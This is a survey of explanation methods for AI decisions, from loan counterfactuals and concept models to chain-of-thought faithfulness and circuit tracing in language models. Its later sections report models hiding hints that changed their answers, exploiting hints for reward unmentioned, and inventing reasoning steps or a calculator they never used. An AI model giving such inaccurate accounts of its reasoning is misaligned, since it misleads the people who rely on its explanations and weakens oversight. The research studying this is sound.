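An obvious reply to the problem of choice is to give people several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this themselves, and *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) supplied a method for generating a varied set automatically. The refused applicant would then learn that the two facts count against her together and that changing either would have been enough, and she could choose the change that suits her. *GAM Coach* (2023) goes further by making recourse interactive, which fits the view of Mittelstadt and colleagues that explanation should be a dialogue.

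But every additional counterfactual reveals more of the model. With the small lender, a handful would be enough to work out who gets a loan. Barocas and colleagues think firms will not adopt such tools if the tools expose their intellectual property. Ustun and colleagues cite an attempt in Germany to reconstruct the Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing. Alternatively, the lender could give each applicant only the counterfactual that suits her best, but it would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to give her more control. A short list of options seems better than either extreme, at least for a lender whose model is too complicated to reconstruct from a few examples.

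Other researchers restrict the search to plausible cases. The simplest restriction keeps every value within the range of the training data, which would have ruled out the grade average of 8.4. Stricter methods require the altered person's values, taken together, to resemble those of people in the data. But Ustun and colleagues criticise methods that consider only changes observed between people in the training data, because these may miss a step that is unusual but possible.

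None of this changes the kind of answer people get. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for individual decisions. In the ordinary sense of these words, not having moved would have been sufficient for the refused applicant but not necessary, because not having missed a payment would also have been enough. A steady income is necessary for everyone, because nobody without one scores more than 50. An applicant without a steady income would probably find it more useful to know this than to be told any single combination of changes.

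### Whether counterfactuals help people predict

By 2022 there were more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, most of them justified by intuitions about what people find helpful. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers, only 21 percent of which included any test with users. The shortage of user tests seems to have continued. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) examines 79 user evaluations published from 2019 to 2024. SHAP appeared in 33 and LIME in 30, but counterfactuals in no more than nine.

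Warren and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests, with 127 people recruited online. Participants learned about an invented app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive, based on units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty. They predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units rather than 4. A second group got a causal statement, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only the verdict. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

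| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, which received no explanation, but the gain was about two more correct answers in 40. The difference in accuracy between the counterfactual and causal groups could easily be chance, but people were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal statements and trusted the app more after reading them. The counterfactual group's ratings were not significantly higher than the control group's, although Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation could make people feel better about a system without giving them any insight into it. The causal statements were rated lowest, perhaps because they only repeated a number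 already on the screen.

The type of fact also mattered. In all three groups, participants got better between the two phases at cases about gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not at cases about weight, units or duration. A lender might therefore do better to write "if you had no missed payments" than to give a precise income, though counterfactual methods are good at producing precise amounts.

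Later experiments with a similar drink-driving app and an invented chemical-safety app had mixed results. In the first, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements but predicted the apps' decisions equally well after either. In the second, 173 people had to say what they themselves would do, such as whether they would drive. The counterfactual group's choices agreed with the app more often overall, because they did better in cases with a good outcome, where driving was legal or the chemical was safe. People who had read causal statements did better in cases with a bad outcome. When the researchers made the apps give wrong verdicts with matching wrong explanations, counterfactuals had no advantage in ratings or choices.

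*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives a more favourable account of recent research, reporting that counterfactuals help users predict a system better than mechanistic explanations do. The drink-driving experiments do not support such a general claim. Byrne is more cautious in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, and says that people's preferences for counterfactuals do not fully match the accuracy of their predictions. She also reports that counterfactuals can influence whether people choose safe or risky options.

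The result for bad outcomes is worth testing on real refusals, since a refused applicant always has a bad outcome to understand. The researchers suspect that people pay most attention to an explanation that explicitly mentions the bad result. If they are right, a lender should not send the counterfactual alone. It could first say that it refused the loan because of the missed payment and the recent move together, then add that it would have approved the loan if either had not happened.

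## Explaining through similar cases and named concepts

A counterfactual about a missed payment is easy to follow because the applicant already knows what a missed payment is. For an x-ray, the same method would list pixels that should have been slightly darker, which would help neither the patient nor the doctor. Instead of using raw features, researchers have tried either showing people similar cases from the training data or describing the decision with concepts people already use, such as "striped" or "bone spur".

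### What makes two cases similar

A program that explains by cases searches the training data for the ones closest to the new case, called its nearest neighbours, and displays a few of them. The result depends on how it measures distance. Suppose the small lender's files contain one applicant of each of the eight kinds. Three reasonable measures then find different neighbours for the refused applicant, who has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move:

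| Measure of distance | Nearest other applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| number of facts that differ | three people, who each differ from her in one fact | 70, 60 and 10 |
| difference in total score | no steady income, a missed payment, no move | 40 |
| difference in the points from each part of the formula | no steady income, a missed payment, a recent move | 10 |

Two of the three people in the first row got the loan, so they hardly explain her refusal. The person in the second row shares only the missed payment with her. The third measure best shows how the model treated her, because the person it selects lost the same 40 points for the same reasons.

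The third measure also treats some visibly different people as identical. Two applicants with steady incomes and no missed payments are at distance zero even if one has just moved, because the formula ignores a move unless there is also a missed payment. Anyone comparing the two files would notice the move and wonder why the program had paired them.

Neural networks have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe a "twin system", in which a network makes the prediction and a nearest-neighbour program explains it. The program multiplies each of the network's internal features by its weight for the predicted class, then finds training images with similar products. Two images may be close by this measure because of a detail that the viewer has not noticed. Experts are better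 at noticing such details, but research cited by Ford and Keane shows that experts lose this advantage outside their own field.

Some methods use a prototype, a typical example of a class, instead of a neighbour. If the lender's five kinds of refused applicant are equally common, the prototype has no steady income, a missed payment and a recent move. This is a fair picture of refusals in general, but the refused applicant has a steady income and might wrongly conclude that the lender had overlooked it.

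### Neighbours for people who cannot read the script

Ford and Keane tested case-based explanations on 98 native English speakers recruited online. The participants judged how well a network had classified 36 images of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that the researchers expected them not to know. The network had misclassified half of the images. With each image, participants saw three training examples of the digit the network had predicted. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours from a twin system, and the other saw neighbours chosen by a new method.

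The new method first makes a prototype P of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images. It then uses LIME, together with a relative of SHAP that scores features over a whole dataset, to find the regions that matter most for that digit. Finally, it picks the three training images N with the lowest value of

L = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where Mᵢ keeps the pixels in region i and sets all others to zero. The image that the network has just read does not appear in this formula. The method therefore picks typical examples of the predicted digit, while the ordinary method picks lookalikes. When the network has misread a digit, lookalikes can make the mistake seem reasonable, and typical examples make it easier to see.

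| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| rating of the network's correct answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| rating of its wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| correct judgements by participants | 65% | 70% |
| incorrect judgements by participants | 21% | 17% |
| seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The feature-guided group was faster and better at recognising errors, and it was no more suspicious of correct answers. Its ratings of trust, satisfaction and helpfulness did not differ significantly from the other group's. Ford and Keane think this may be good, since people got better at judging the answers without becoming more trusting of a system in an unfamiliar field.

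Every participant saw neighbours of some kind, so the study cannot show whether neighbours are better than no explanation. The examples also helped people check the network's answer, which is different from understanding how the network reached it. A loan applicant could not use examples this way, because she could not tell by looking at them whether a refusal was correct. The lender would also have to show her other people's finances.

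### Finding a concept inside a trained network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a trained network responds to a concept, even if the concept was never one of its inputs or labels. They call it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst would go through these steps:

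1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the units in one layer produce.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to it, towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photo, calculate whether a small step in the direction of v would raise or lower the network's zebra score h.

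The last step is to calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. In a layer with only two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photo (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photo. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction. Analysts therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras. The score does not measure the size of the effect. A concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every photo scores 1, while one that raises it a lot in 60 percent of photos scores 0.6.

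With TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier, although nobody had trained it to recognise gender. They also trained networks on photos with captions written into them and checked whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, which the TCAV scores closely matched. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge which one a network relied on, they were right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

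A medical test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At grade 4, the network responded to the signs that doctors use. At grade 1, it also responded to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. This was one doctor's reaction to one network, but it is the kind of disagreement that a domain expert can act on, although TCAV itself gave her no way to make the change.

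The analyst's label may also describe the direction badly. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the vector labelled "CEO" may partly represent suits.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that predicts the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays. The first part of the model estimates ten things that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The second part predicts the severity from those ten estimates alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that estimate and the model will recalculate the severity. This is called an intervention, and she can also use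 it to see what the model would have predicted without the spur.

Like a counterfactual about a loan, the answer describes how the model behaves, not how the world works. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany severe arthritis without causing it.

Developers can train the two parts independently, using the true concepts for the second part. They can also train them in sequence, so that the second part learns from the first part's estimates, or jointly, by minimising

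error in the output + λ × errors in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network, on the knees and on photos of 200 bird species with concepts such as wing colour:

| Model | Knees: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| in sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
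| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

For the knees, the named concepts cost no accuracy. For the birds they did, though joint training recovered most of the loss.

Somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and the reader has to know what they mean. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a collection of chest x-rays with 13 labelled concepts. A layperson can recognise some, such as a fracture, but it takes a nurse or physician to recognise an enlarged heart, and a radiologist to recognise others.

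### When a concept carries more than its name

Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to improve its predictions. A concept's value may then contain information beyond what the concept's name describes, which is called concept leakage.

Suppose the small lender uses a network to read bank statements. The network gives each of the three facts a value between 0 and 1, and the lender puts these values into its formula. An applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no recent move should score 60 and get the loan. But gamblers default more often, so during joint training the network learned to give those with steady incomes a value of 0.6 for income instead of 1. If this applicant gambles, her score is 50 + 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 52, and the lender refuses her.

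A value of 0.6 still counts as "yes" at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so a test of the network's accuracy on concepts would not reveal the problem. A loan officer would read "steady income: yes" and not know that the decision had depended on gambling. If she corrected the value to 1, the score would return to 60, but the correction would remove the information about gambling. Correcting a concept can therefore make predictions worse if the hidden information was useful.

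Concepts can also acquire extra meaning through their labels. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A photo of a crow whose wings are hidden is still labelled "black wings", and a model can only predict that label correctly by recognising the crow from something else.

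λ affects how much leakage can occur. Koh and colleagues set it to 1 for the knees but to 0.01 for the birds, so errors in the bird concepts counted for very little. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and warns that its results depend heavily on them. Leakage would explain joint training's advantage on the birds, but the advantage doesn't prove leakage, because the jointly trained model also predicted the concepts slightly better, with 3.1 percent wrong instead of 3.4. Independent training is the safer choice for a lender that wants each value to reflect only the concept it is named after, since it never rewards the network for mixing gambling into the value for income.

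### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts made predictions more accurate, but they simulated the corrections by inserting the true values. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether people get the same benefit when they make the corrections themselves.

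Their first study had 12 participants with expertise in dermatology, from trainees to consultants. Each looked at ten images and decided whether each one showed melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They also saw predictions from a model that was right about seven of the ten images, along with concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which they could change with sliders. Half also saw saliency maps.

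The experts were right 78.3 percent of the time, and using the sliders made almost no difference. Seven of them made 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts, but leakage could produce the same pattern.

The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 81.8 percent of cases when they left the concepts alone, but in only 65.6 percent when they changed one. The first figure is higher than the model's accuracy. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped the experts judge how far to trust the model. But the experts may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the sliders did not cause the difference. The study also cannot show whether seeing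 concepts helped the experts, because all 12 saw them.

The second study did include people without explanations. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model that suggested moves. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One model suggested the best move 98.9 percent of the time in tests and the other 81.3 percent. Participants chose the best move this often:

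| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| move and concepts with sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| move and concepts with sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Concepts alone seem to have helped with both models, but the evidence is weak because the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would double it to 0.084. Players who saw the accurate model's concepts would have done even better by accepting every suggestion.

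The sliders did not significantly improve play overall, though people who used them with the inaccurate model did better than those who did not. Lay players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (86.7 percent against 77.1 percent), whereas the dermatologists had agreed less with its original diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that people without expertise follow the model when they are unsure, and warn of misplaced trust.

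### Knowledge that has no name yet

TCAV and concept bottlenecks only work for concepts that somebody can name or illustrate in advance. A model that outperforms every human may also use patterns that experts have no word for. The chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is a good place to look for such patterns. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can read many human chess concepts from its network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the same program for concepts that people lack.

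They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a weaker version of the program preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along worse lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The idea is that AlphaZero preferred the chosen line because it contained more of some concept, and that v represents this concept.

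Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions that illustrated a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the directions. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could reproduce those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

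The surviving concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through cases. They picked positions that fitted each concept and gave them as puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

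| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Chess players know this trick, but here the pawn move also made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes another lesson that failed to teach its concept,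 which involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before that lesson but rejected it in a new puzzle afterwards. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is about right given that it tested only four people. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, which could easily be luck. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results this mixed imply at least 0.3, but the gain would still be more than twice the error.

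It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the particular concepts or only learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely, because grandmasters look for unusual ideas all the time. They could tell the two apart when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, because they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games and it improved much less. A larger study could use a similar control with people by giving some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before the final test.

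## Language models' own explanations and the computation behind them

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from chess positions because the program has no way to describe them, but a language model can answer questions in words. It is a neural network that developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes a reply by making one such prediction after another. An applicant who was refused a loan could ask it why, and then ask why her brother got one. It could also word the same finding differently for a patient and a radiologist. These answers are much closer than a list of numbers to the way people explain things to each other, so language models seem to solve the whole problem.

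A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by choosing words that fit what came before. It has learned from human writing what a good explanation of a loan refusal sounds like, and it can write one even if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with the refusal. Somebody therefore has to check the explanation. The right check depends on whether the model is describing another system's decision, explaining its own answer afterwards, or writing out its working before it answers.

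### Putting another model's numbers into words

The small lender could give a language model the refused applicant's Shapley values (+20 for the steady income, −25 for the missed payment and −15 for the recent move) and ask it to write her a letter. The model might correctly write that the missed payment counted most against her. But it might add that people who move are unreliable, which is not in the numbers. Or it might tell her that she would have scored 45 without the move, when the lender's formula would have given her 60. She is less likely to spot that mistake in a well-written sentence than in a table. Even a letter that reports the Shapley values without error can be no more faithful to the formula than those values are.

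Developers can at least automatically check the figures in a language model's explanation. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a system that answers questions about the units inside small networks, such as which ones respond to dogs. It looks up stored statistics, inserts them into fixed sentences and passes these to a language model, which writes the reply. A program then compares the figures in the reply with the stored ones. In each of the 96 configurations, they matched in more than 94 percent of replies.

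The retrieved material supported a much smaller share of the statements, about 70 percent at best. A reply could therefore quote every number correctly and still make claims that did not come from the statistics. The program that counted supported statements may have missed some, but a lender that checks only the figures in its letters would not catch the sentence about people who move.

### Reasons after the answer and working before it

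In the lender's case, anyone with access to the formula can compare it with the letter. Such a comparison is harder if a language model made the decision itself. Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model and asks whether to approve her. The lender can ask for reasons after the model answers, or have the model write out its working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models specially trained to produce long chains of thought.

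A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can influence that answer because the model takes its own earlier words into account when it chooses the next ones. This makes it more promising as a record of the computation than an explanation written after the answer, which cannot have influenced it. But the model may still reach its answer in a way that the chain of thought doesn't describe.

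One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains of thought short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on that step. The results varied substantially between tasks, so a finding that a model's reasoning is faithful on one task may not hold on another.

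Lyu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the model translate a question into computer code, which an ordinary program then runs. The code accurately describes the steps taken after the translation. The lender could similarly have a language model read the file and fill in the three facts, then use the formula to calculate the score. The lender would still need to check how the model had decided that her income was steady. The approach also does not work for questions that nobody can turn into code.

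### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness needs no access to the inside of the model. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations mention the hint.

If a hint changes a model's answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the explanations for 12 of those 30 answers mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. The other 70 questions are excluded because the hint did not change their answers, so there was no influence to report.

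For the lender, the hint could be a note in the file saying that the branch manager would refuse this applicant. If the model approves her without the note and refuses her with it, the note changed the decision. A letter that mentions only her missed payment would then be unfaithful, although she would have no reason to doubt it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to the prompts, such as a supposed expert's suggested answer, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their chains of thought did not mention these features.

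Those experiments came before reasoning models were common. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader cannot treat detail as a sign that an explanation is complete.

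These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that rewarding models according to fixed rules may encourage them to mention the cues. Chen and colleagues found that training on correct outcomes improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

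### Newer models and the problem of counting

Young (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Lie to Me*. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a general academic test and 198 on graduate-level science. The models have open weights, so anyone can download them, and the most recent date from early 2026. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had used, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

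The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Rates were lowest for consistency hints (35.5 percent) and for hints in which the user suggests an answer (53.9 percent), although Young had expected them to be lowest for hints in metadata and hints about how a grader would mark the answer. The result for user suggestions is relevant to the branch manager's note, which is a hint of that kind.

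Which text people see also matters, because reasoning models usually write their working separately from their final answer. In a keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the workings but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. He takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in the answer. A keyword search cannot establish that, because final answers are typically shorter, and a passage can contain the word "hint" without conceding that the hint decided anything. Even so, an applicant who receives only the final answer is likely to miss something that an auditor could find in the working, so the lender should keep both.

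All these rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Young used a search for fixed patterns, followed by a panel of three language models. In related work, he applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between two models, or between Young's figures and those from 2025, therefore mean little, but the gap of 50 points between the best and the worst model is harder to attribute to the choice of method.

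Even if a model acknowledged every planted hint, its explanations could still be unfaithful, because a real file contains many influences that nobody planted. The rate of acknowledgement also depends on the kind of hint. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful chains of thought in response to ordinary prompts without artificial hints.

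Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very useful for supervision, because a supervisor can catch misconduct without a full record of the computation. Researchers call this usefulness monitorability. It requires less than faithfulness does, but models do not automatically have it, and Meek and colleagues found that it varies sharply between model families.

### Tracing the computation itself

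Researchers can use planted cues to show that an explanation left something out, but they have to examine the network to find out what the model did instead. They cannot simply read off what each unit does, because a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. It has far more units, but only about a hundred are active for each word of a text. Its training minimises

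error in imitating the original + λ × activity of the new units

where the first part keeps the imitation accurate and the second keeps most units switched off. Many of the resulting units respond to something that people can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers call them features, but they differ from input features such as income, so "internal features" is a clearer name.

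To explain one output, researchers then go through five steps:

1. They run the prompt and record which internal features are active.
2. They look at passages of text in which each of these is most active, give it a label, and group those with related meanings.
3. They calculate how much each internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output.
4. They remove the features and links that contribute little.
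5. They suppress or replace some of the labelled groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected.

The contribution in the third step is the activation of the earlier internal feature multiplied by the weight of the link. If a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 3 and its link to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. These contributions form a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer. The features in this graph are labelled afterwards, whereas TCAV tests a concept that the analyst has chosen beforehand.

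*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph contains a direct link between the two cities, which the model could have memorised, but it also has a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a memorised link would not have led to the capital of California.

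### How 36 + 59 became 95

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it gave the right answer, 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The traced computation instead ran along two paths at the same time. One path worked with rough sizes and arrived at a sum somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits. An internal feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated another feature for sums ending in 5. The network then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

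The explanation was therefore plausible but unfaithful. It was partly right, since the network did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the graph contains no step in which the network carries a 1, and the explanation omits the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the longer prompt in which they asked for a one-word answer and found the same internal features active, so the different wording of the two questions does not explain the mismatch.

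They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. Training also adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, but didn't require it to use the textbook method. Similarly, a model that decides on loans could write a good refusal letter because it has read thousands of them, regardless of how it assessed the application.

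Other models may add differently, and a trace from one model does not show how another works. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these spirals. This method may be similar, because a position on a spiral can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, but it may also be different.

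### A worked answer that runs backwards

Tracing can also test whether a chain of thought matches the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model problems in which it had to compute an intermediate value and multiply it by 5. In one, the value was the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that this was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had indeed used the square root of 64.

In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. The researchers told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and went from there to the answer. According to the graph, however, it had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to find an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

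To confirm this, the researchers changed the suggested answer. The model's working for the cosine ended at whatever answer they suggested, while its working for the square root always reached the correct one. The suggestion is another planted cue, but here the trace also shows how the cue affected the answer. When the researchers gave no hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of any real calculation, though the researchers note that the model might have done some that their method cannot detect.

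The researchers chose these examples because they already suspected what they would find. An auditor examining a loan decision would not know where to look. The graph also does not show why the model used the hint.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence in July 2026 that a model's reports about itself are not always guesswork, despite what the addition example might suggest. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examines which parts of its internal activity a model can report, and whether it also uses those parts to work out answers.

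Their method, the Jacobian lens, resembles the gradients behind saliency maps. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words that the model writes now or later. The effect in any single text depends heavily on that text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations, h, by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that those activations generally make the model more likely to produce. The words on the list need not appear in the reply.

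In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer in the activations with an equally strong one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The answer therefore depended on that pattern, which was not just a by-product of a choice made elsewhere.

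The researchers also split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens captures and the rest. The captured part is small, typically 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part across 14 categories and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five |
|---|---|
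| the lens patterns themselves | 88% |
| the part of the full representation that the lens captures | 59% |
| the rest of the representation | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the rest of the representation from re-creating the lens patterns at later layers, its effect fell to zero. So a model's ability to name a concept depends on a small fraction of its representation of that concept.

The lens patterns affect the model's words partly by construction, because the method looks for patterns that do. More surprisingly, the model also uses them to work out answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer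 changed from 8 to 6.

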